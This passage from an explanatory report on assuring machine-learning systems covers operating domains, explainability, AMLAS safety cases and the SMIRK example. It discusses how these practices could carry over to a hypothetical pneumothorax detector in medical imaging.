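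Developers of a system that finds the runway in camera images would first specify the airports, weather, light and approach angles in which it may operate. They would then have to show that the training and test data are complete and representative of those conditions. This helps them find missing conditions, but the data can still contain a spurious cue. For example, there might be plenty of images of snow and of every airport, but all the snowy ones might come from airports with the same approach lights. Developers would have to check combinations of conditions to notice this.

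EASA's idea of explainability serves two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need to examine how the system reached an output, which also requires recorded data. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand and use in the time available. A heatmap would be weak evidence for either group, because heatmaps often highlight cues that a model does not use.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS

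A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed a method for learned components at the University of York. They name healthcare as one of the fields with such systems. The method has six stages, shown here for an imagined pneumothorax detector:

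| Stage | What the developers would have to show for the detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | Its job is to find untreated pneumothorax in adult emergency patients, and a radiologist also reads every image |
| Safety requirements | It must find at least 90% of cases without a chest drain, and adding a drain to a healthy patient's image must not trigger an alert |
| Data | The training and test sets contain enough patients without drains, from several hospitals |
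| Training | The choice of network and settings suits these requirements |
| Verification | Testers who did not train the detector confirm the results on data kept separate from training |
| Deployment | It still meets the requirements on the hospital's own scanners, and staff know what to do when it fails |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, combined with ISO 21448, to SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The full AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Diagrams break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The researchers tested SMIRK in a simulator under a deliberately narrow set of conditions, so the example shows that a team can complete the process, but not that the brake would be safe on a real road.

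A safety case shows a reviewer which claim each test supports. If the developers had tested the detector only on patients with drains, the requirement about untreated patients would have no supporting evidence. But if nobody had written that requirement, the safety case could look complete.

### What carries over to medicine

Medicine could most easily adopt written operating domains and safety cases, because they require no new technology. A description such as "adult chest radiographs" could become a list of permitted scanners, views, age groups and treatments. Software could then reject images outside the list if it had reliable information about each image. This is not guaranteed, because Selby and colleagues found gaps and errors in image headers.

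Handing over control can be easier in medicine than in a car, because a detector can withhold its answer and leave the image to a radiologist, who usually has more time than a driver taking the wheel at speed. This works only if the software detects the problem. An emergency patient with an untreated pneumothorax is well within the detector's intended domain, so a model that relies on chest drains as a sign of the disease could miss it without triggering a monitor.

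Simulation carries over to medicine only in part. Developers can paste a marker into a radiograph or imitate another scanner's contrast, but a realistic untreated pneumothorax is much harder to render than a mug because the simulator would need to reproduce how the disease varies between patients. A generator trained on existing radiographs might also add the chest drain used to treat the condition.

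Fleet logs are the hardest practice for hospitals to copy. Waymo could see from its own records that a car had passed a school bus with its stop arm out, but a hospital can't identify a missed disease from its logs until someone makes the correct diagnosis, possibly at another hospital. Patient privacy and incompatible record systems make it harder to combine the evidence from different hospitals. Hospitals could still agree to report missed cases in a common format that includes the scanner, the treatment already given and the version of the model.
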